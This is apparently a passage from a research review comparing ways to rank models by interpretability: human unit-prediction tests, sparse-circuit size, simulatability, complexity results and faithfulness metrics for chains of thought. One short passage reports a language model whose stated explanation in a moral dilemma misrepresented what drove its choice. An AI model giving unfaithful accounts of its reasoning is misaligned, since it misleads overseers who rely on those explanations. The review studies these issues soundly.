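In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested people instead of using a fixed list of concepts. They chose 84 units at random from each of nine image models. A participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and was then asked which of two new images activates it strongly. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. It measures whether people can predict how a single unit responds, not what the whole model will do. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

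The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but their interpretability scores were all around 80%, and most of the differences between those scores were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

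The scores of around 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues retested two of the models using slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, accuracy fell sharply. The units people understood best in the easy version were also not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one. A ranking based on the easy task might therefore not hold for a unit's ordinary behaviour.

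Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem. Participants can sometimes choose correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. To measure this, they replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about it. People should then have been guessing, but they did better than that, and by different amounts for the two models tested:

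| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the room left above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses. The last row uses a different correction, which produces a tie. This correction is at least as natural, since a model with a baseline of 60% can rise by only 40 points. The experiment is good evidence that the raw scores are not comparable, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

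In their own test, participants study a feature and then either click on the part of a new image where they expect it to respond or describe it in their own words, so there is no wrong answer to eliminate. The features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of parts, few of them active at once. Using these features allows for concepts that a model spreads over several units. A click score of 50 corresponds to chance, and the description score measures how well the description fits the images that activate the feature.

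| Model | Trained on | Clicks | Descriptions | Participants' confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller model | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

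The results of the two tests mostly agree, even though participants do quite different things in each, which is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl looked for. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks, so ranking the models by how well people said they understood them would have been misleading. CLIP grades the descriptions, including those of its own features, but six other graders gave similar results.

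Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' further claim that interpretability is unrelated to capability. Correlations between the models' interpretability scores and their performance ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for ImageNet accuracy and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing images into labelled regions. None of the six correlations was statistically significant, but all were negative, so the data are compatible with a substantial trade-off.

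### The smallest circuit for a task

The best case for comparing models by a single internal number comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which should make it easier to trace what the model does.

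They compared these models with ordinary, dense ones on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron or another single channel in the network.
2. Fix each switched-off node at its average activation over the pretraining data.
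3. Train the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving few nodes on.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
5. Count the edges, which are the non-zero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The gap was similar at other target losses. When the researchers instead removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

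This design avoids several problems with other metrics. Both models do the same tasks equally well and have similar general ability, so the gap can't simply reflect a difference in accuracy. The researchers also tuned the pruning separately for each model and task, which makes it less likely that the settings favored one model. And because edges can be counted, a ratio of 16 is at least meaningful.

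However, making a model of fixed size sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

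### Is a smaller circuit easier to understand?

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To test the proxy, they spent about a day on each of three circuits that looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and they could explain all of it. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that a stray bracket in a comment would inflate it. Both changes caused errors in the model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

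Successful predictions like these are strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit. However, they did not also spend a day studying a dense model's circuit, so nobody knows how much a 16-fold reduction in edges improves understanding. Cutting a circuit from 160 edges to 10 would probably help a reader far more than cutting one from 160,000 to 10,000.

A second measure in the same study suggests the opposite ranking. A node that is only ever on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength also matters. Gao and colleagues forced every node in their circuits to take one of two values and measured how much the task loss rose. Among models with the same total number of weights, the loss generally rose less in those with more non-zero weights. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the models with the smallest circuits may have nodes that are harder to describe.

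The result can also depend on what is counted. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image model and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as American alligators. Each circuit had to reproduce its own model's decisions equally well.

| Model | Weights in the circuits | Nodes in the circuits, as a share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Baseline | 15.0% |
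| 70% of weights removed | About 3 times fewer | 15.6% to 15.8% |
| 90% of weights removed | About 9 times fewer | 15.8% to 15.9% |

The pruned models look far simpler when measured by weights but are slightly more complicated when measured by nodes. The weight count falls because pruning removes weights everywhere, and Zhang argues that nodes are what a reader has to interpret. A control model given the same additional training but no pruning also had larger circuits, by 0.24 percentage points, so part of the increase in nodes came from that training. Even the dense circuits contain about 11,000 of the model's 74,160 nodes, too many for a person to follow.

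Gao and colleagues count edges, so the same cause could explain some of their 16-fold advantage, but probably not all of it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead, and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Also, Zhang's models, unlike OpenAI's, were made sparse only after training, and a model that is sparse while it learns may organise its computation differently.

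### Does the result depend on how researchers find the circuit?

Any measurement of a circuit depends on what researchers do to the rest of the network, a choice known as the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation. They conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

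Drori found the same sensitivity in circuit size. Setting the removed nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. The simple task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name took about 10 nodes with zeros and around 100 with averages. Circuit size also depends on how the method handles normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. In a pruned network, this step amplifies the few remaining signals, so a circuit can succeed with parts that had little influence in the full model. Preventing the amplification made the circuits much larger.

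Changing the ablation, like changing the explanation method, can reorder two models if it shrinks one model's circuits more than the other's, and neither ablation is obviously the right one. Zhang reports a case in which the way the switches were trained changed the gap between two models, though not their order. Circuits in one heavily pruned model were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's when all the images of a class came first, but only 1.46 points larger when the images came in shuffled order.

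Pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model does not perform. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of cases right. The real pronoun task needed a smaller circuit, which is somewhat reassuring, but finding a small circuit does not prove that the model works that way.

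A second difficulty is that one behaviour can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

One of Drori's experiments shows how much such circuits can differ. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could pick the right word from the gender of the first name or from the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave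 the right word an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits used the second name as a shortcut, which the full model evidently does not rely on.

Models can still be ranked by the size of their smallest circuit, because that size is a single number even if many circuits share it, but the ranking may not reflect transparency. If the smallest circuit for model A is a shortcut and the smallest for model B is the mechanism B uses, we can't infer from A's smaller number how easily we could understand A. Pruning also gives only an upper limit on the smallest size, since a better search might find a smaller circuit. For example, Gao and colleagues got much smaller circuits from their trained switches than from an older method that keeps the nodes with the highest attribution scores.

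Redundancy causes a related problem, because a person who understands a small circuit may understand only one of several pathways to the same output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 16 circuits in a small story-writing model. At 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the next word. But for some prompts, much of that probability remained after the circuit was deleted, because other pathways supported the same word.

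Some circuits do identify weights that matter to the model. Zhang removed 70% of an image model's weights, then put back only the ones inside the original circuit for a given class. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes overall, while putting back the same number of weights from elsewhere undid at most 42%. A fair comparison of models could require each circuit to pass a test of this kind before its size counts. A reply to Drori's post suggests also disabling randomly or adversarially chosen sets of nodes outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination. Drori wants to know whether OpenAI's result holds with a pruning method that passes a good test of faithfulness, and that experiment is the most likely to settle the matter.

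### Has anyone ranked large language models this way?

The field's best-known benchmarks are designed to compare interpretability methods, not models. MIB mainly compares methods of finding circuits and other mechanisms, and SAEBench compares kinds of sparse autoencoder. Zhang points out that such benchmarks hold the model fixed, as Samek and colleagues did when they compared heatmaps.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability published in November, proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. The framework does not score the models themselves. The survey also covers model diffing, in which researchers look for internal differences between two related models. This can reveal a great deal about both models without showing which is more transparent.

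The 2026 comparisons of language models use small research models. The most useful is Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), because it tests OpenAI's conclusion without pruning circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. They counted a rule as good if it applied to no more than half of the text and if the weight recovered at least 75% of its effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second.

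| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on one new text | Passes reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The order is the same in every column, and it also held when other language models wrote the rules. The size of the gap varies much more, with OpenAI's model scoring about 3 times as high as Pythia-70m in the first column and almost 40 times as high in the last. These two models also trained on different text, and rules written as Python functions may simply suit Python code. The comparison between Drori's two models is fairer, since they share an architecture and training data.

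Even there, the choice of unit favours the sparse model. Single weights in the dense models rarely have much effect, so any rule about them is hard to confirm, and few researchers would choose to read a dense model weight by weight. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a trained dense model's weights as products of sparse ones, which gives smaller circuits. A dense model's score can thus improve because someone has found a better way to read it.

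Sparse models do better than similar dense ones on both circuit size and the single-weight test. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, training with sparse weights probably makes small language models easier to analyse part by part. This finding doesn't help to choose between two large commercial models, which both have dense weights, and nobody appears to have published a ranking of such models by their internals.

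One obstacle is that researchers often study large models through more readable substitutes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 sparser attention through extra training, and only about 40% to 50% of the most important attention heads for two tasks were the same before and after. Other substitutes, called cross-layer transcoders, are trained to imitate a model's layers using features that are easier to interpret. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model whose workings were known, and the transcoders turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations with the same outputs. If this happened more with one large model than with another, the first model would look simpler because its substitute was less faithful.

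## Can human predictions or computational complexity decide which model is more transparent?

Measuring a model's parts doesn't establish whether anyone can do something useful after reading them. In a simulatability test, researchers show people a model, ask them to predict its output, and count the correct answers. This is an experimental version of Lipton's idea of working through a model by hand, although many versions let people predict the output however they like. Researchers don't need a faithfulness score for this test, because they check the predictions against the model's actual output.

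In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They made artificial datasets simple enough for every model to reach 100% accuracy, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

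Each participant saw one model of each kind. For each model, they first worked out the output for a given input, then predicted the output after a small change to that input, with no space to redo the calculation. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time on each task.

| Model | Output for the first input | Output after a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
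| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

Trees came first on both tasks. Logistic regression beat neural networks on the second task, where people did no better than chance on the networks. On the first task, the four-point gap between these two models could easily be due to chance, so a study with only that task would have found no clear order between them.

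The presentation may also have affected the results, because participants saw each tree as a flow chart but the regressions and networks as worksheets full of multiplications. A calculator that filled in the worksheets might have narrowed the gap. The number of operations matters too, even within one model. One example tree takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, and people made more mistakes on trees when an input needed more operations. They consistently failed on the largest networks, which took over 100 operations, but the study had no trees or regressions of similar size for comparison.

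### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the main design, some participants had a model that used two features of the apartment and others had one that used eight. Some could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments. The two-feature model was

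predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's actual price. People who could see the two-feature model's formula guessed the prediction best. People who could see the eight-feature model's formula guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula.

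The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used typical American prices, but not in the third, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. The effect returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared when a warning pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing the apartment's layout.

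A visible two-feature model is therefore the best choice if people need to predict what it will do, but a hidden one may be better if they need to catch its mistakes quickly and without a warning. This doesn't mean that hiding the weights makes a model more transparent, because the test measured what laypeople noticed in a short online task, not what a careful reader could find out. The researchers designed the trap by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms, which would have been much harder with a black box.

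### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Nobody can work through a large language model by hand, so newer studies test whether its explanations help someone predict its answers to similar questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, for example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If these predictions are right with frequency *a*₀ and *a*₁, then

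normalised simulatability gain = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

The study measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy an explanation delivers. It covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, and five language models made the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about that particular model.

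Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

The gain is a reasonable way to grade explanations, but it can mislead as a way to rank models. Here is an invented example:

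| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without the explanation | 90% | 60% |
| Correct predictions with the explanation | 92% | 76% |
| Normalised gain | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Model B's explanations are more useful, but people given both models' explanations would still find model A much easier to predict. Ranking the models by gain would penalise model A for being predictable from its answers alone.

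The gain also depends on who makes the predictions and on the test questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people and language models as judges, and explanations helped both. Chains of thought raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by 0.302 on average and a stronger one's by 0.149, because the stronger judge already predicted fairly well without explanations. Explanations often helped the weaker judge most when a key term in the question changed, such as "car" to "sports car". The changes for which they helped the stronger judge most included ones like "all birds" to "some birds".

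The order of two models can even reverse when a different reader makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict how other models would respond to altered prompts. The original models' explanations didn't help the predictors. After being trained to explain themselves, the models made confident, specific statements that helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones. A weak predictor would therefore rank the trained version of a model above the original, while a strong predictor would rank it below. This study looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which may be harder to explain than behaviour on the tables of patients, employees and so on used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

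### How hard is it to answer a question about a model?

A mathematical standard can avoid differences between readers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model by how quickly the work of answering a question about them grows with their size. Their models take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output. One question, which they call minimum change required, is:

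Given a model *M*, an input *x* and a number *k*, is there an input *y* that differs from *x* in at most *k* places and for which *M*(*y*) ≠ *M*(*x*)?

A rejected loan applicant who wants to know the fewest changes that would get the loan approved is asking this question. Suppose the lender uses the following decision tree:

- If the applicant has a high income, accept them if they have no debts and reject them otherwise.
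- If the applicant has a low income, accept them if they have both a guarantor and savings, and reject them otherwise.

An applicant has a low income, savings and debts, but no guarantor, so the tree rejects them. We can find the fewest changes that would reverse this decision by working up from the questions at the bottom of the tree. At each question, keeping the applicant's answer counts as 0 changes and changing it counts as 1. We then add the number of changes still needed further down.

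| Question in the tree | Applicant's answer | Cost of keeping it | Cost of changing it | Fewest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings? | Yes | 0 | Always rejected | 0 |
| Guarantor? | No | Always rejected | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Debts? | Yes | Always rejected | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| High income? | No | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

The applicant needs only one change, finding a guarantor. This method considers each question in the tree once, so a tree with twice as many questions takes about twice as much work. Linear models are also easy, because one can change the inputs in order, starting with those that move the total furthest towards the threshold.

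This shortcut fails for neural networks with hidden layers, where the effect of one change can depend on the others. Trying every combination of up to ten changes to 100 inputs would take about 19 trillion attempts. Cleverer methods may be much faster on many networks, but Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve the problem for every network in time that grows only as a fixed power of the model's size.

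They call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is in a lower complexity class for it. The order depends on the question:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fewest changes that flip the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of this applicant's answers that guarantees the output? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
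| With some answers fixed, how many possible applicants would the model accept? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The second question can be difficult even for a tree because the smallest set may include inputs that aren't on the path the tree took. The path to this applicant's rejection uses their low income and lack of a guarantor. But having debts and no guarantor would also ensure rejection, whatever their income. These two sets are easy to find in a tree with four questions, but the number of sets to consider doubles with every extra input.

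### One decision or every decision

These questions are local, because each concerns a particular applicant or group of applicants. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, add global versions, which concern the model's behaviour on every possible combination of input values. One example is to find the smallest set of inputs that always determines the output. For the loan tree, that set contains all four inputs, because each one changes the decision for some applicant.

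| Smallest set that determines the output | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one applicant | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| For every applicant | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The local question is easier to answer for linear models than for trees, but the global question is harder. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global set, so for a tree one can try removing the inputs one at a time. For a linear model, one can answer the local question by adding up each input's contribution. The global question is hard because one must check whether any combination of the chosen inputs brings the total close enough to the threshold for the other inputs to push it across.

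On this global question, linear models are in the same complexity class as neural networks, so the result doesn't support the common belief that linear models are more interpretable. Decision trees have a more consistent advantage over networks than linear models do. Bassan and colleagues study five questions, each in a local and a global version, and trees are in a lower class than networks for nine of the ten and in the same class for the other.

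### Why these results can't rank two networks

Results about classes of models usually can't distinguish between two language models, because both are neural networks. Barceló and colleagues do prove, under further assumptions, that some shallower networks are more interpretable than some deeper ones. But their theorem applies only to a restricted type of network, and the smallest gap it covers is between 6 and 36 layers.

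Even with a large difference in depth, the theorem describes the hardest networks of each kind, not any particular network. A small neural network can copy the loan tree exactly. It would belong to the hard class, but it would have only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could list all its decisions and answer every question above. A tree with a million questions belongs to the easy class for minimum change required, but no person could read it.

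Researchers could instead time a program that answers the same question about both networks. The running times would be evidence about those two networks, but a different program might reverse their order, just as a different explanation method can change a ranking by AOPC.

A task that is easy for a computer can also be hard for people. Computing a network's output, or recomputing it after a small change, takes little time by this standard. Yet Slack and colleagues' participants did no better than chance at predicting how such a change would affect a tiny network's output. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they acknowledge that it depends on the choice of questions.

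### Does transparency depend on the reader?

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that when we ask whether a system is interpretable, we should specify to whom. They distinguish six roles: people who create a system, operate it, make decisions with it, are affected by those decisions, supplied its training data, or audit it. For a loan model, the applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants will use this knowledge to game the model.

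People in different roles often ask different questions about a model, and the complexity results show that the question can change which model ranks as more transparent. An applicant who wants the shortest complete reason for a rejection would prefer a linear model to a tree, at least in the worst case. An auditor who wants to check that an applicant's sex never affects a decision would prefer the tree, because Bassan and colleagues show that finding inputs that never matter is easy for trees and hard for linear models. Still, *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) points out that a person's role is a rough guide to what they need. For instance, an auditor might want the same detailed view of a model as its developers but lack their expertise.

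Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, agree that interpretability depends on the user, but they try to confine this dependence to the starting assumptions. Researchers first state what makes a model understandable to a particular kind of user. After that, Barbiero and colleagues say, how interpretable the model is becomes a formal property that researchers can calculate without a user study. They work this out for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, who needs three things:

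- *Shared meanings*: the model's concepts match the user's. If the user thinks one apple is rounder than another, the model's score for "round" should also be higher.
- *Dependence on concepts*: the output changes only if a shared concept changes. Turning an apple upside down makes it no less round, so it should not affect the prediction.
- *Manageable combinations*: the model combines concepts in a way the user can follow.

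The third assumption can reverse a ranking. If the user can follow only straight-line formulas, a linear model passes and a decision tree fails, but the opposite happens if the user can follow only rules with fixed cut-offs and the tree uses those cut-offs. The framework allows either assumption, so it can't determine which model is more interpretable without a description of the user.

The second assumption gives a score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of the output's sensitivity that the concepts do not account for. Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 labelled concepts, scored below 0.1 with only its 500 or so most active concepts. Chains of thought from Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, scored above 0.8.

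These two scores do not rank models fairly, because one concerns concepts built into a model and the other text that a model writes. The concept score also tends to improve as the number of concepts grows, even if the concepts are irrelevant. In a network layer with 4,000 dimensions, for example, 500 random directions would account for an eighth of the sensitivity on average. A fair comparison would need to adjust for the number of concepts and the size of each model.

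Tim Miller drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that explainable AI should build on how people explain things to each other, which is another reason to study readers. Barbiero and colleagues cite him and think their framework can accommodate this through its description of the user, but such a description can leave out something important. Bathrooms and square feet are familiar concepts, and most adults can follow a formula that multiplies and adds them. The two-feature apartment model therefore seems to meet all three assumptions, yet people who saw its formula were worse at noticing its mistake. Barbiero and colleagues accept that claims about what people can predict or do with a model need user studies.

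The two views are therefore closer than they first appear, because both require any claim that one model is more transparent than another to specify for whom. On Barbiero and colleagues' view, model A can be ranked as more interpretable than model B for any user who fits the stated assumptions. On Tomsett and colleagues' view, A can be ranked as more interpretable for a particular group, such as loan applicants or auditors, given what that group wants to know.

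Almost any applicant, auditor or developer would rank some pairs of models, such as a decision tree and its heavily pruned copy, in the same order, so not every ranking is arbitrary.

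## What should be done when the metrics disagree?

After researchers choose a reader and a kind of transparency, they still need a metric, and metrics meant to measure the same thing often conflict. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang used four attribution methods to explain a classifier's prediction for a short film review. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency, and word omission, which scores each word by deleting it on its own, ranked first. The two swapped places on a metric based on the share of words one must remove to flip the prediction.

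Such conflicts also affect comparisons between models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four language models on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. On average, the metrics disagreed on 48.3% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. Switching from the first metric to the second lowers the share of explanations rated faithful by about 30 percentage points for Llama-70B but only 10 for GPT-4o-mini, so the gap between these models changes by about 20 points.

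Sometimes two metrics disagree because they apply different standards, as Young's graders did, and then it makes sense to report both. But they may also disagree because a metric doesn't work. To find out, researchers need to test the metrics on cases where they already know the right answer.

### Testing metrics on explanations

Chan, Kong and Liang proposed diagnosticity for this purpose. For a metric *F* and two explanations *u* and *v* of the same prediction,

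diagnosticity = P(*F* scores *u* above *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*).

The difficulty is knowing which explanation is more faithful. They took one explanation in each pair from a real attribution method and filled the other with random numbers, on the assumption that the real one is very likely to be better. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. Four of their six metrics show the range:

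| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words removed before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word causes a flip | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric scores far worse than guessing, mostly because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely flips a prediction, so both explanations usually score zero and tie. Comprehensiveness gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong, even though random numbers should be easy to beat. Averaging over many texts would make it more reliable for choosing between explanation methods.

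Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, created a more demanding test with tabular data. They started with exact explanations of a logistic regression model and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong inputs, which made the set less faithful at each step, and then checked three metrics:

- *Ablation* measures how far the classifier's performance falls as features are altered in order of importance. It got steadily worse, as it should.
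- *Prediction gap* measures how far the output moves when the top few features change. It did not follow the known order.
- *Bottleneck distance* measures how closely a set of explanations resembles the other sets. It hardly responded until half of the explanations were wrong.

Bottleneck distance favors explanations that agree with the others, so if most of the available explanations are poor, a poor one will probably get the best score. Prediction gap depends heavily on how many features are changed. On a dataset of spam emails, the top-ranked version of integrated gradients changed at 12 features and again at 42. Across the real datasets, Barr and colleagues found little agreement among the three metrics.

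Random numbers and shuffled rows don't work for explanations in ordinary language. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit the facts stored in a language model. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so for the first copy, a good metric should score it higher than "she is a lawyer".

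They tested seven metrics on four tasks, mostly making the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt. These are the scores on two tasks for metrics that apply to chains of thought, where 0.5 is the level of guessing:

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
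| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. Paraphrasing was the most reliable. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference was statistically significant in only five.

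The results for replacing the reasoning with dots are the most worrying for anyone who wants to rank models. On the factual questions, this metric usually favoured the right explanation for Qwen and the wrong one for Gemma, so a difference between the two models' scores would be very hard to interpret. The edits may not always have worked, especially on a task about analogies, but Zaman and Srivastava found strong signs that they worked on the factual questions.

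### Does training for one metric improve the others?

If several metrics measure the same property, a model that improves on one should usually improve on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a procedure called FaithMATE:

1. Sample 40 chains of thought for each question.
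2. Score them with one faithfulness metric.
3. Train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Measure the trained model on all the metrics.

The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. Four of the six metrics alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. The fifth is CC-SHAP, and the sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes.

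| Training metric | Test metric | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | Another of the four | 96 of 144 |
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The other five | 47 of 55 |

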